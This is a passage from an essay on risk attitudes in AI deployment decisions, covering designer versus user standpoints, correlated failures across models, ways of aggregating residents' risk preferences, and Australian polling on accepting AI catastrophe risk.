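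A designer with a k of 2 prefers the certain rescue in each case alone, but the gamble for all hundred together. If she could reconsider before each accident, she might abandon her policy every time, like the chooser in Allais's example who gives up her plan. She can avoid this by fixing the rule in the software beforehand, as Samuelson's colleague had to commit to all hundred tosses. Thoma points out that nobody has to be inconsistent if the user makes the single choice and the designer makes the one covering many cases.

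### Whom should the system stand in for?

Thoma gives several arguments for the user's standpoint. One appeals to liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and other powerful bodies should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. People reasonably disagree about risk, so each user could have their own setting. Another is that users feel responsible for what their systems do. The owner of a self-driving car decides to use it, may be inside when it crashes, and has to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a choice she would have rejected and could not control is a heavy burden.

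The main argument for the designer's standpoint is that it almost certainly gives a better total result. In the rescue case, the cautious policy saves about 50 fewer lives per hundred choices. Designers also choose for all the copies, so building a cautious system for each user would mean ignoring deaths they can foresee. Thoma adds an argument about luck from Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. If two people use the same car in the same way and only one happens to meet a stumbling pedestrian, it seems unfair to blame only the unlucky one. This is a reason to hold all the owners together, or the company, responsible.

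Users can sometimes agree to the designer's policy, for example when cars that coordinate their driving prevent traffic jams and everyone gets home sooner. But in the rescue and lane-changing cases, one user's results don't depend on what the other systems do, so a common policy leaves each user with the same odds as before and only replaces a cautious choice with a bolder one. Thoma concludes that a risk-averse user would not endorse it. The people who need rescuing might, because if they don't know which accident they will be in, the bolder policy gives them a better chance of being saved.

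The designer's standpoint also has a political drawback. Thoma notes in a shorter article that before automation, individual drivers and medical staff made many of these choices themselves, within limits set by law. Adopting the designer's standpoint gives companies and governments control over those choices. It also means that some systems will act against the considered judgment of the people they replace.

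Thoma argues that it is hard to hold designers and users jointly responsible for what an AI system does, as many writers do, if their standpoints call for different designs. It seems unfair to blame designers if the cautious cars that users wanted cause more deaths in total, or to blame a local authority if the risk-neutral rescue centre it used saves nobody when it could have saved one person for certain. Each party can reasonably ask for a system that makes sense from its own standpoint, but no single design can satisfy both. Negotiation doesn't remove the difficulty, because the parties must first agree whether they are negotiating about one accident or thousands.

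Thoma does not say which standpoint should take priority, and thinks the answer may depend on the context. The two standpoints differ less for users who face the same risk often. A hospital network that triages thousands of patients a year can average over its own cases, so for everyday errors it is in much the same position as the designer.

### When cases go wrong together

Thoma's calculations assume that the cases are independent, and much of the argument for the designer's standpoint depends on this. The effect of dropping the assumption is easy to calculate. Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. If a single case has variance V, and the correlation between any two cases is ρ, then over n cases:

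Variance of the average = V × ((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

The first part in the brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρ × V, however many cases there are.

In the rescue case, V is 2.25. The table shows how correlation changes the prospects of the bolder policy. The middle rows approximate the total with a normal distribution (a bell curve).

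| Correlation | Chance of doing worse than the safe policy, 100 cases | Same, 10,000 cases | Score per 100 cases with k = 2 (safe policy: 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04% | practically 0 | 142 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.05% | 138 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 7% | 129 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 15% | 122 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 27% | 103 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75 |

Increasing the number of cases from 100 to 10,000 barely helps when the correlation between them is 0.1. If they are fully correlated, a hundred rescues either all succeed or all fail, so the designer faces the original gamble with a hundred times as many lives at stake.

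The bolder policy saves 150 people on average in every row, so a risk-neutral designer should always choose it. But correlation weakens Thoma's reason for a cautious designer to choose it too. When k is 2, the cautious designer returns to the safe policy once the correlation reaches about one third.

Correlation can come from a faulty update, from training data that left something out, or from a mistake about the odds. Suppose the designer thinks the true success rate is equally likely to be 34 or 66 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but the correlation is about 0.1, because each failure makes the lower rate more likely. The chance of saving fewer than 100 people is then about 23 percent, compared with 16 percent in the table for nearly the same correlation. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how likely a bad total is.

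Policies with a small advantage are even more fragile. Thoma notes that a risk-neutral centre would choose the second accident even if the chance of success there were only 34 percent, which would save an average of 1.02 lives. If cases were independent, the chance of doing worse than the safe policy would fall to 1 percent after about 27,000 rescues. A correlation of just 0.001 between cases would keep that chance at roughly a third or higher, no matter how many rescues there were.

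### Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model share its weaknesses. If hospitals or employers bought different models, the models' failures might be more independent, but recent studies suggest that using different models helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Errors may therefore become more alike as models improve.

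Researchers often convert a set of correlated sources into the number of independent sources that would be worth as much. For n sources with correlation ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), which rearranges the variance formula. A hundred rescues with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

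Other studies give different estimates, but most also find that models make correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so switching models helped but left the errors far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models acting as judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

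In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the models had very similar error patterns across 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. A buyer can therefore sometimes find two models with different weaknesses, but only by testing them on the task in question.

Average correlations can also make joint failure look rarer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the multiple is uncertain. But Chen also proved that two groups of models can have the same accuracy and pairwise correlations and still differ in how often every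 model in the group fails at once.

These studies compare different models on the same questions. The rescue calculation needs the correlation between different cases that one deployed system handles, so 0.39 cannot go directly into the formula. The studies are most relevant when many deployers meet the same difficult input, such as a new disease that looks like a common one. Having several suppliers may then offer little protection.

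Evidence about deployers who rely on the same model is harder to find. Kim and colleagues note that there is little research on firms that share an algorithm, so they simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 percent. If every firm used the same model for the same job, it would be 75 percent.

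Diversity also had drawbacks in the simulation. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection of models. When all firms used one model, the applicants who got offers ended up at firms they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from.

### Sharing one loss among many people

Even when failures are fully correlated, a society may make the loss bearable by dividing it among its members. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved in 1970 that, under certain conditions, a government can ignore risk and judge a public project by its average net benefit. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes their explanation that the government spreads the risk of each investment over many people. The result does not depend on pooling many investments.

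The proof works because the burden of a small financial risk grows roughly with the square of the amount at stake. If a million taxpayers share a risk equally, each bears about a trillionth of the burden that one person would bear alone, so their combined burden is about a millionth of that person's. Samuelson made a similar point about insurance. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, but if twice as many owners share the same ships, each owner's risk falls. He thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses, each risking $1 to win $2.

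Foldes and Rees argue in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) that the theorem's conditions seldom hold. The government must collect all the gains, pay all the losses and pass the result on through taxes. The project's returns must be independent of people's other income, and each person's share must approach zero as the population grows. But some projects affect a small group, some provide public goods that people don't divide between them, and the returns of many basic industries rise and fall with national income. Even when a project's returns are independent of private incomes, the tax system can create a link between them.

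Some AI failures come close to meeting the conditions. Suppose a tax agency's software overpays thousands of refunds in the same week. The errors are fully correlated, but the treasury can spread the cost across so many taxpayers that none of them notices. The agency therefore has a good case for choosing its software by average cost, provided the possible loss is small compared with the national budget.

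Taxpayers can share the cost of compensating an injured patient, but the patient still has the injury. A failure that shut down banks or power stations would violate the condition about income, because people would have to pay for it just when they were earning less.

### Which risks average out?

Suppose a regulator has to choose between the steady and the variable triage systems for a thousand hospital networks like the first one. The steady system causes 10,000 serious harms a year, and the variable system causes 7,800 on average. If bad years occur independently across networks, the chance that the variable system does worse in a given year is only about 1 in 10,000, so even a fairly cautious regulator should choose the variable system. But if one faulty update reaches every network at once, there is a 10 percent chance of 60,000 harms in a year. The regulator then faces the first network's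 choice at a thousand times the scale, and the steady system is again the better choice once k exceeds about 1.41.

Everyday mistakes, such as misreading one patient's unusual symptoms, are closer to the independent case. They are frequent enough for a developer to measure, and they mostly average out over thousands of patients, so the argument for risk neutrality about them is strong. The argument is much weaker for a fault in the model or update that all the hospitals share, because more uses then mean more people harmed at once, with no greater certainty about the total.

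Developers have some control over how correlated failures are. Suppose the developer updates 50 networks at a time and catches any fault before updating the next group. In a bad year, the variable system would then cause 60 harms in each of 50 networks and 2 in each of the other 950, or 4,900 in total. The steady system causes more than twice as many every year, so even a regulator who looked only at the worst case would choose the variable system.

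## How should the attitudes of many people who share a risk be weighed?

A regulator who approves a triage system for a thousand hospital networks decides for millions of patients whose attitudes to risk differ. Some would refuse any chance of a year with 60 harms, while others would consider only the average number of harms. The hospitals can't run a separate system for each attitude, so one level of caution has to apply to everyone.

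### Why not ask everyone?

A rule that nobody may expose another person to a risk without consent, as a surgeon may not operate without the patient's, would forbid almost every activity. A woman who drives to work puts every pedestrian on her route at some small risk, and a single refusal would be enough to stop her from driving. In the triage case, nobody could list the people to ask, because nobody knows who will fall ill next year. If the hospital has nurses do the sorting instead of the software, it exposes patients to the nurses' errors, which the patients haven't consented to either.

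An exemption for very small risks doesn't solve the problem. A one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible for one person, but if a product imposes it on 50 million people, about 50 of them will die.

Sven Ove Hansson (2003) holds that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that other considerations can override it. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gets to use the roads in return. Patients are exposed to the errors of triage software but may get faster treatment. On this view, someone who lives under a delivery drone's flight path and never orders anything has a good complaint unless the company offers something in exchange.

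The main difficulty is deciding when an exchange benefits a person. A cautious patient may think faster treatment is not worth the chance of a year with 60 harms, while her neighbour thinks it is well worth it. If the patient's own risk attitude determines whether she benefits, she can block the system by being cautious enough, and the consent problem returns. If someone else's attitude determines it, we still need a rule for choosing whose attitude to use.

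### Justifying a risk to each person

Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. It is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, so small benefits to a million people do not add up to outweigh one person's death.

Ex ante contractualists, including Aaron James and Johann Frick, compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualists compare what actually happens to people. The two views conflict in Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of being unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. An ex ante contractualist can justify the riskier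 vaccine to every child, since a tiny chance of death seems better than certain paralysis. But about a thousand children will die if it is used, and each of them has a worse complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist has to choose the safer vaccine.

Moderate caution doesn't change the ex ante answer much. With a k of 2, the chance of death counts as about 0.2 percent rather than 0.1, and most parents would probably still choose the riskier vaccine.

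Critics of the ex ante view object that it would permit researchers to conscript a few random citizens for a fatal experiment that could save many lives. If each citizen's chance of being selected is smaller than their chance of being saved by the research, the scheme improves everyone's prospects. Frick replies that we must be able to justify every step of a policy to the people it affects, and nobody could justify the last step, the experiment itself, to the people conscripted for it. This rules out the experiment, but it also means that whether people have a complaint can depend on when they become identifiable as victims. A hospital might learn in June that its triage software fails patients with a rare blood disorder. Those patients would then have a complaint that they did not have in January, even though the software has not changed.

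The ex post view has trouble permitting ordinary activities such as air travel, which gives each passenger a modest benefit but will eventually kill someone on the ground. That person's complaint is stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train. Ex post contractualists can discount a harm by the probability that it happens to anyone. But that probability is close to 1 for a system with millions of uses, so the discount makes almost no difference for the products that matter most here.

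Even if the ex ante view is right, it doesn't settle how cautious to be. Its defenders must still say whether justifying a risk to someone means accepting that person's own risk attitude, as Thoma points out in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*.

### Do unchosen risks need a stronger justification?

Most people think it matters whether someone chose a risk. A rock climber and a man who lives beneath a construction crane might face the same chance of death, but the climber has weighed the danger against the enjoyment and decided to climb. Her choice is some evidence that the risk is worth it by her own standards, and nobody has such evidence about the man. Philosophers also distinguish the results of a deliberate gamble, which Ronald Dworkin called "option luck", from misfortunes that happen to people without their choosing. It is easier to ask people to bear their losses when they chose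 the risk.

Choice comes in degrees, however. A patient who walks into an emergency department has chosen to go there, but an ambulance patient has not, and neither has chosen the software. A resident may be free to move away from a risk but unable to afford the move.

A stronger justification also doesn't require a more cautious risk attitude. A regulator could count an injury to a bystander as twice as bad as the same injury to a user, then choose the system with the best average outcome. The regulator's values would give bystanders more protection, while its risk attitude would stay neutral. Compensating bystanders is another way to meet the higher standard. To conclude that a company should be more risk-averse with bystanders, we need a further argument, such as Buchak's claim that nobody can fault a chooser for being careful with a stranger.

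### Five rules for a divided neighbourhood

Suppose a company wants to replace the crew that controls a waste incinerator with an AI system. A thousand people live next to the plant. With the crew in charge, every resident loses 10 days of good health a year to smoke. With the AI system, every resident would lose 2 days in a normal year and 100 in a year when the system fails. They all breathe the same air, so they all get the same outcome.

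The residents agree about these numbers but differ in their risk attitudes. Of the thousand, 400 are risk-neutral, 590 have a k of 2, and 10 would not accept any chance of a 100-day year. By Buchak's formula, the AI system scores −100 + r(p) × 98, where p is the probability of a normal year. It beats the crew when r(p) is above 90/98, or about 0.918. This gives each rule a limit on the probability of failure it would accept:

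| Rule | Highest acceptable chance of failure in a year | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto by the most cautious | 0% | The 10 residents who accept no chance of a bad year |
| Most risk-averse reasonable attitude | about 3.2% | Cautious residents, beyond what most of them ask for |
| Average attitude | 4.6% | Nobody fully, but cautious residents more than neutral ones |
| Majority choice | 4.2% | The 590 moderately cautious residents |
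| Risk neutrality for all | 8.2% | The 400 neutral residents and the company |

If the chance of failure is 4.4 percent, residents lose an average of 6.3 days a year with the AI system, compared with 10 with the crew. Of the five rules, only the average attitude and risk neutrality would allow the AI system.

A veto amounts to the consent requirement. Even if the chance of failure fell to one in a thousand, which would cut the average loss to about 2.1 days, ten people could stop the other 990 from having cleaner air. A veto also protects whatever is already in place, which may not be the cautious option. If the AI system were already running and any resident could veto a change, a single risk-neutral resident could keep it running.

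The second rule in the table excludes extreme attitudes, so it needs a limit on reasonable caution. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022), Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. On the curve used here, that is a k of about 2.6, which none of the thousand residents has. If the chance of failure were 3.5 percent, 990 of them would want the AI system, but the rule would still forbid it. Buchak recommends such caution only when people's attitudes are unknown, so a survey of the neighbourhood would remove her reason for it.

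Tobey Scharding argues that honouring every individual's risk attitude would be unworkable. According to Thoma, Scharding proposes that a public risk is justifiable if the average risk attitude in the population would accept it. The table uses the average of the residents' risk functions, which gives everyone some influence but can give extreme attitudes a lot. Without the ten residents who accept no chance of a bad year, the limit would be 5.2 percent instead of 4.6. Richard Pettigrew would go further and give cautious people extra weight when a decision might harm the group. If every risk-averse resident counted twice, the limit would fall to 4.1 percent. The argument about unchosen risks gives some support to extra weight of this kind, but it doesn't establish how much.

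Majority choice ignores how strongly the minority feels. If 190 of the moderately cautious residents became risk-neutral, risk-neutral residents would become the majority and the limit would jump from 4.2 to 8.2 percent. The result also depends on who votes. If the whole city votes, people who save on waste collection and live far from the smoke may outvote the neighbours. These people may have the same risk attitudes as the neighbours but different interests.

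Risk neutrality gives residents the most days of good health on average, and nobody has to measure anyone's attitude to apply it. It also suits the company, which saves the crew's wages and isn't exposed to the smoke. But the argument that independent risks average out barely applies here, because a failure harms all thousand residents at once.

### When everyone prefers the plan that turns out worse

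In the incinerator case, the residents share one outcome, so we only have to combine their attitudes. A deeper problem arises when different people do well in different circumstances.

Suppose a health authority buys ambulance-dispatch software for two districts of equal size. One product is dependable. The other works very well if next year's emergencies resemble its training data, and otherwise brings no benefit. Everyone agrees that the two possibilities are equally likely. Each district counts as one person, and benefits are measured in units of welfare. One district is cautious, with a k of 2, and the other is risk-neutral. Plan X gives the dependable product to the cautious district, and plan Y gives it to the neutral district, where it works slightly better.

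| Plan | State 1: emergencies resemble the training data | State 2: they do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Cautious district 4, neutral district 9 | Cautious district 4, neutral district 0 |
| Y | Cautious district 9, neutral district 4.2 | Cautious district 0, neutral district 4.2 |

Both districts prefer X. The cautious district gets 4 for certain, which it prefers to a coin flip between 9 and 0 because it values that flip at only 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The neutral district values the same flip at 4.5, which is better than a certain 4.2.

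An impartial comparison of the outcomes ignores which district gets which amount. In state 1, plan X gives one district 9 and the other 4, while Y gives one district 9 and the other 4.2. In state 2, X gives 4 and 0, and Y gives 4.2 and 0. So Y is better in both states, even though both districts prefer X.

Simon Blessenohl proved in 2020 that conflicts like this are very hard to avoid when people have different risk attitudes. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, notes that Blessenohl's proof places much weaker constraints on society's preferences than Buchak's theory would. Mogensen draws on both philosophers and traces the conflict to three conditions:

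- **Ex ante Pareto:** if everyone's prospects are better under one plan, by their own risk attitudes, we should prefer that plan.
- **Anonymity:** two outcomes are equally good if the same number of people are at each level of welfare, whoever those people are.
- **Weak dominance:** we should not strictly prefer a plan if another plan's outcome is at least as good in every state.

The example fits these conditions. Ex ante Pareto requires preferring X. Anonymity lets us swap the districts when we compare outcomes, and Y is then better in both states, because one district gets 0.2 more and the other gets the same. Weak dominance therefore forbids preferring X. The conflict would remain if the neutral district got exactly 4 under Y, because the two plans would have equally good outcomes in each state and both districts would still strictly prefer X. The extra 0.2 creates a conflict even with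 a weaker dominance principle, which applies only when one plan's outcome is strictly better in every state.

We can't dismiss the districts' agreement as a mistake either. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, accepts that a planner may sometimes override a unanimous preference, for example if people have false beliefs or less evidence than the planner. But the case for deferring is very strong when everyone shares the same evidence, knows what is good for them and has a reasonable risk attitude, as is true in both districts. Concern about inequality is another common reason to override unanimous preferences, but it doesn't explain this conflict, which remains when the two plans produce identical distributions.

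Combining the districts' attitudes into one doesn't help. If the authority applies a collective risk attitude to total welfare, it compares 13 or 4 under X with 13.2 or 4.2 under Y, and chooses Y however cautious it is. Used this way, Scharding's average and Pettigrew's weighted average would both select Y, which neither district wants. A vote between the two plans would select X.

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, proved a related result about two requirements that seem natural. A society should become more risk-averse when its members do, and it should prefer a risky option if everybody prefers it. A society that meets both requirements must always share the risk preferences of one individual, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

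### Three ways out

The authority could stop deferring to risk attitudes and choose plan Y. Pettigrew thinks this should not trouble anyone who wants to maximise total welfare, because Y is guaranteed to produce more of it. This argument is less convincing if people value safety for its own sake. In that case, the cautious district's 9 under Y comes with a risk the district did not want, so perhaps we should count it as less than 9.

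Cibinel objects to adjusting welfare in this way. Suppose you know someone is in pain, and you care only about their welfare. You would rather learn that they are risk-averse and in less pain than that they are risk-seeking and in more pain. If risk attitudes changed how well off people are, in some cases you should have no preference between the two. That seems wrong, although Cibinel does not consider the argument conclusive.

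Alternatively, the authority could reject the dominance principle and choose X. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) illustrates a familiar reason to doubt the principle with two patients who have equal claims to a single kidney. Many people think a doctor should hold a lottery, although either way one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't. The dominance principle implies that the lottery is no better than picking a patient. But this example gives only limited support to X, because a fair lottery gives two people equal chances at the same good, while X gives each district the kind of prospect it prefers. Buchak's theory also fits poorly with the lottery. If both patients have a k of 2, each half chance is worth a quarter of a kidney, so the lottery's total score is half that of giving the kidney to either patient outright.

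Rejecting dominance can give a planner reason to avoid free and accurate information, which is strange for a public body buying software. Nebel illustrates the problem with a planner who could learn the true state by turning over a napkin. Similarly, suppose the authority could run a free test that reveals whether next year's emergencies will resemble the training data. Whatever the result, the authority would then be comparing two certain outcomes and would choose Y. Both districts would therefore want it not to run the test.

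The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives a larger example in *Assessing risky social situations*. Climate change might help people at high latitudes and hurt those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without climate change, but nobody's prospects are worse beforehand, because everyone has a chance of benefiting. A planner who looked only at people's prospects would judge climate change harmless, even though it is certain to hurt one group or the other.

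For a contractualist, choosing X is less strange, because the authority owes each district a justification and can tell both that they got the prospect they preferred. Mogensen thinks deference to risk attitudes belongs in contractualism. It fits poorly with consequentialism, on which only the value of outcomes matters. Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) had already proposed a contractualist solution that accounts for risk attitudes through the complaints people could make. Districts that buy their own software would probably end up with X anyway, since each would choose the product it prefers.

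One could also say that an outcome is better when people wanted the gamble that led to it. Imagine two patients and two medicines. One medicine fully cures one of them, with equal chances for each, and the other partly cures both. If the patients are bold, the full cure for one person might be the better outcome, and if they are cautious, the partial cures might be. Cibinel proves that theories of this kind either fail to respect the value of welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even in choices that involve no risk. It would be hard to explain to a bold patient why a cautious one should get the last dose of a medicine that is certain to work. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* similarly reports that no method of evaluation can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore risk attitudes when there is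 no risk.

The third way out is to restrict which attitudes count. Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat use a somewhat different dominance principle, described by Thoma, that rules out an option if another is certain to bring both higher total welfare and a more equal distribution. They argue that satisfying both this principle and ex ante Pareto requires applying a single risk attitude to everyone, either neutral or risk-averse.

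The original two-district example does not quite violate their principle, because in state 2 plan Y produces a higher total but also a wider gap between the districts, 4.2 instead of 4. It does if the cautious district's worst result under Y is raised from 0 to 0.3, which gives Y the higher total and the smaller gap in both states. The cautious district then values Y at 2.475, so it still prefers X, as does the neutral district. If the authority treated both districts as risk-neutral, or assigned both the same level of caution, the districts would no longer both favour X.

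But a shared attitude does not always settle the choice. Mogensen adapts an example from Nebel in which Afryea and Beom-seok both have the preferences that Allais described. They prefer A, the certain million, to B, and they prefer D, a 10 percent chance of $5 million, to C. One plan gives Afryea A and Beom-seok D, and another gives Afryea B and Beom-seok C. Both people prefer the plan with A and D, but the pair of prizes is the same under both plans whichever ticket wins. If ticket 100 wins, for example, one person gets $1 million and the other gets nothing under both plans. If the plan with B and C also pays a few dollars to whoever ends up poorer, it has a higher total and a smaller gap between the two people on every ticket, but both still prefer the plan with A and D.

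If risk attitudes work as Buchak describes, assigning everyone the same cautious attitude can still leave a conflict. Risk neutrality avoids the conflict, as does representing everyone's caution with the same curved utility function, in which each extra unit of welfare counts for less. Either solution overrides the attitudes people actually have, and Nissan-Rozen and Fiat acknowledge that a duty to defer to known attitudes could undermine their argument.

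The answer depends on the kind of failure the authority is worried about. When everyone does well or badly together, as at the incinerator, the only dispute is about how to combine different risk attitudes. If people share a risk attitude, judging by their individual prospects and judging by the possible outcomes lead to the same choice. The conflict with dominance arises when one group's success tends to come with another's failure, or when only some people face the gamble.

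### People whose existence depends on the choice

These rules all assume that the same people will exist whatever we choose, which is often false over longer periods. Buchak argues that we should be very risk-averse when a decision mainly affects large numbers of future people, whose risk attitudes we can't know. Pettigrew argues that this kind of caution could lead someone who wants to maximise total welfare to favour human extinction, because humanity's future might go terribly wrong if it survives.

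Mogensen objects that we can't apply respect for risk attitudes to such choices in any obvious way. To calculate what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know how well off they would be in every outcome. If a person doesn't exist in some outcomes, they have no level of welfare there, and the calculation can't be done. One could assign zero welfare to people who don't exist, but Mogensen finds it incredible that a nonexistent person could have a level of welfare, just as it couldn't have a height or a weight.

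We could count only the risk attitudes of people who are certain to exist. Mogensen thinks this is acceptable in principle, but it makes respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the distant future, where hardly anyone's existence is certain.

A more ambitious approach calculates each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, and then takes a risk-weighted average over the possible populations. Mogensen shows that this can give absurd results. His example has three equally likely states, and everyone has a k of 2. Under gamble G, total welfare is 4 in the first state and 10 in each of the others, and each state has a different population. Gamble H is the same except that the third state also includes Csaba, whose life is worth living and has a welfare of 1. The approach scores G at about 6.7 and H at only about 4.6, though it would be strange to think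 that adding Csaba makes the gamble worse.

The score falls because Csaba's existence gives the second and third states the same population, so the method treats them as one gamble. Afryea has a welfare of 10 in one of these states and 0 in the other, and Beom-seok has the reverse. With a k of 2, each of their prospects is worth 2.5, and Csaba's is worth 0.25. The method therefore values the two states together at 5.25, although total welfare is at least 10 in both.

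Mogensen's objection hardly affects a hospital buying triage software for next year, because nearly all the patients will exist whichever product it chooses. It applies directly to software that helps fertility clinics select embryos, because the choice of software can determine who is born. A child born after one choice might have a hard life but no alternative prospect to compare it with.

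## How much AI risk do the public, users, experts and companies accept?

An authority that wants to respect or average people's risk attitudes first has to find out what they are. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls, which show that many people worry about AI and want strict rules for it. These people may be risk averse, but they may also think the danger is high, see little benefit in AI or have a personal stake in the outcome.

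### As safe as flying

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) comes closer than most polls to measuring how much AI risk people would accept. In its 2025 edition, 94 percent of the 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

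Respondents give up nothing by saying they expect AI to be as safe as flying. Even a risk-neutral person would want AI to be as safe as possible if they could have that without giving anything up, so the 94 percent is little evidence of risk attitudes. It is also unclear what "as safe as flying" would mean for AI. Suppose an AI service answers a billion questions a day, and each answer carries the same risk of death as one flight. The service would kill about 33 people a day, or 12,000 a year, which is about 80 times the roughly 150 people a year killed in aviation.

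Noetel adds that, according to expert forecasters, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, and compares the danger to five Dreamliner crashes a day. The ratio seems to compare average deaths per year worldwide, since 150 deaths times 4,000 is 600,000 a year, or about 330 for each of five airliners a day. That compares like with like, but the 1-in-30-million figure is a risk per flight. Among 8.2 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 14,000 for each person, the same as the risk from taking 2,200 flights. For someone who flies twice a year, AI would be about 1,100 times as dangerous as flying.

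A bigger problem is that aviation's 150 deaths come from accident records, while the 600,000 is an average over possible futures, in most of which no AI catastrophe happens. Noetel cites forecasts that put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 percent. If we spread a 2 percent chance evenly over 75 years, an average of 600,000 deaths a year implies a catastrophe that kills 2.25 billion people.

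This comparison of averages assumes risk neutrality. A risk-averse person would consider the gap wider than 4,000 to 1, because the deaths from AI would come all at once, while someone who doubts the forecasts would consider it narrower. Respondents who expect "AI systems" to be as safe as aircraft may also have been thinking of medical software or chatbots, whereas the forecasts are about global disasters.

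### What does support for a ten-year delay show?

Two other SARA questions asked people to weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of catastrophe. Noetel reports that 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut that risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

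A risk-neutral person could also give these cautious-sounding answers. The ten-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, so a risk-neutral person should support it if a catastrophe would be more than about 22 times (1/0.045) as bad as the delay. For someone with a k of 2, the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts as 0.95 squared without the delay and 0.995 squared with it. The difference is 0.0875, so this person should support the delay if a catastrophe would be more than about 11 times as bad. The same method works for the 1 percent risk.

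| Answer | Risk-neutral person gives it if | Person with a k of 2 gives it if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support the ten-year delay | Catastrophe is over 22 times as bad as the delay | Catastrophe is over 11 times as bad as the delay |
| Refuse the 1 percent risk | Catastrophe is over 99 times as bad as the benefits are good | Catastrophe is over 49 times as bad as the benefits are good |

The delay question separates these two people only if they think a catastrophe would be between 11 and 22 times as bad as waiting. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring slightly better software would probably put the ratio far above 22, while someone who expects it to cure cancer soon might put it below 11. People who don't want advanced AI at all see the delay as a benefit, so they can support it whatever they think about risk. Australia may have many such people. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe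 AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 76 percent of Australians said they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

Refusing a 1 percent risk is more puzzling. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, the average person has 40 years left to live, and only the life-years of people now alive matter. Taking the gamble would then give each person a 99 percent chance of gaining 20 years and a 1 percent chance of losing 40. A risk-neutral person would accept any risk below one in three. To refuse at 1 percent, a person would need a k of about 40. Buchak's limit for reasonable caution corresponds to a k of about 2.6.

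Risk aversion alone is therefore unlikely to explain why half of the respondents refused. They may care about the generations who would never be born, which makes extinction far worse than each person losing 40 years of life. They may doubt that the risk would stay at 1 percent or that AI would deliver the benefits. Some people also refuse on principle to trade lives for other benefits, however small the risk.

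It is also hard to know how people interpret such small numbers. A respondent might read "5 percent" as a real danger and "0.5 percent" as almost none, and support the delay for that reason. Researchers could check this by giving a random half of the sample a version in which the delay cuts the risk from 0.05 to 0.005 percent, a benefit a hundred times smaller. If support stayed near 80 percent, respondents would be reacting to the idea of a safer future rather than to the probabilities.

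Respondents also face no consequences if they choose badly. Holt and Laury's participants took more risks when the payoffs were hypothetical, so polls could understate how cautious people would be in a real decision. But a delay is also easier to support when it is hypothetical, because respondents give up nothing. These effects push in opposite directions, and researchers can't expose people to a real catastrophe to find out which is larger.

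### Do the risks outweigh the benefits?

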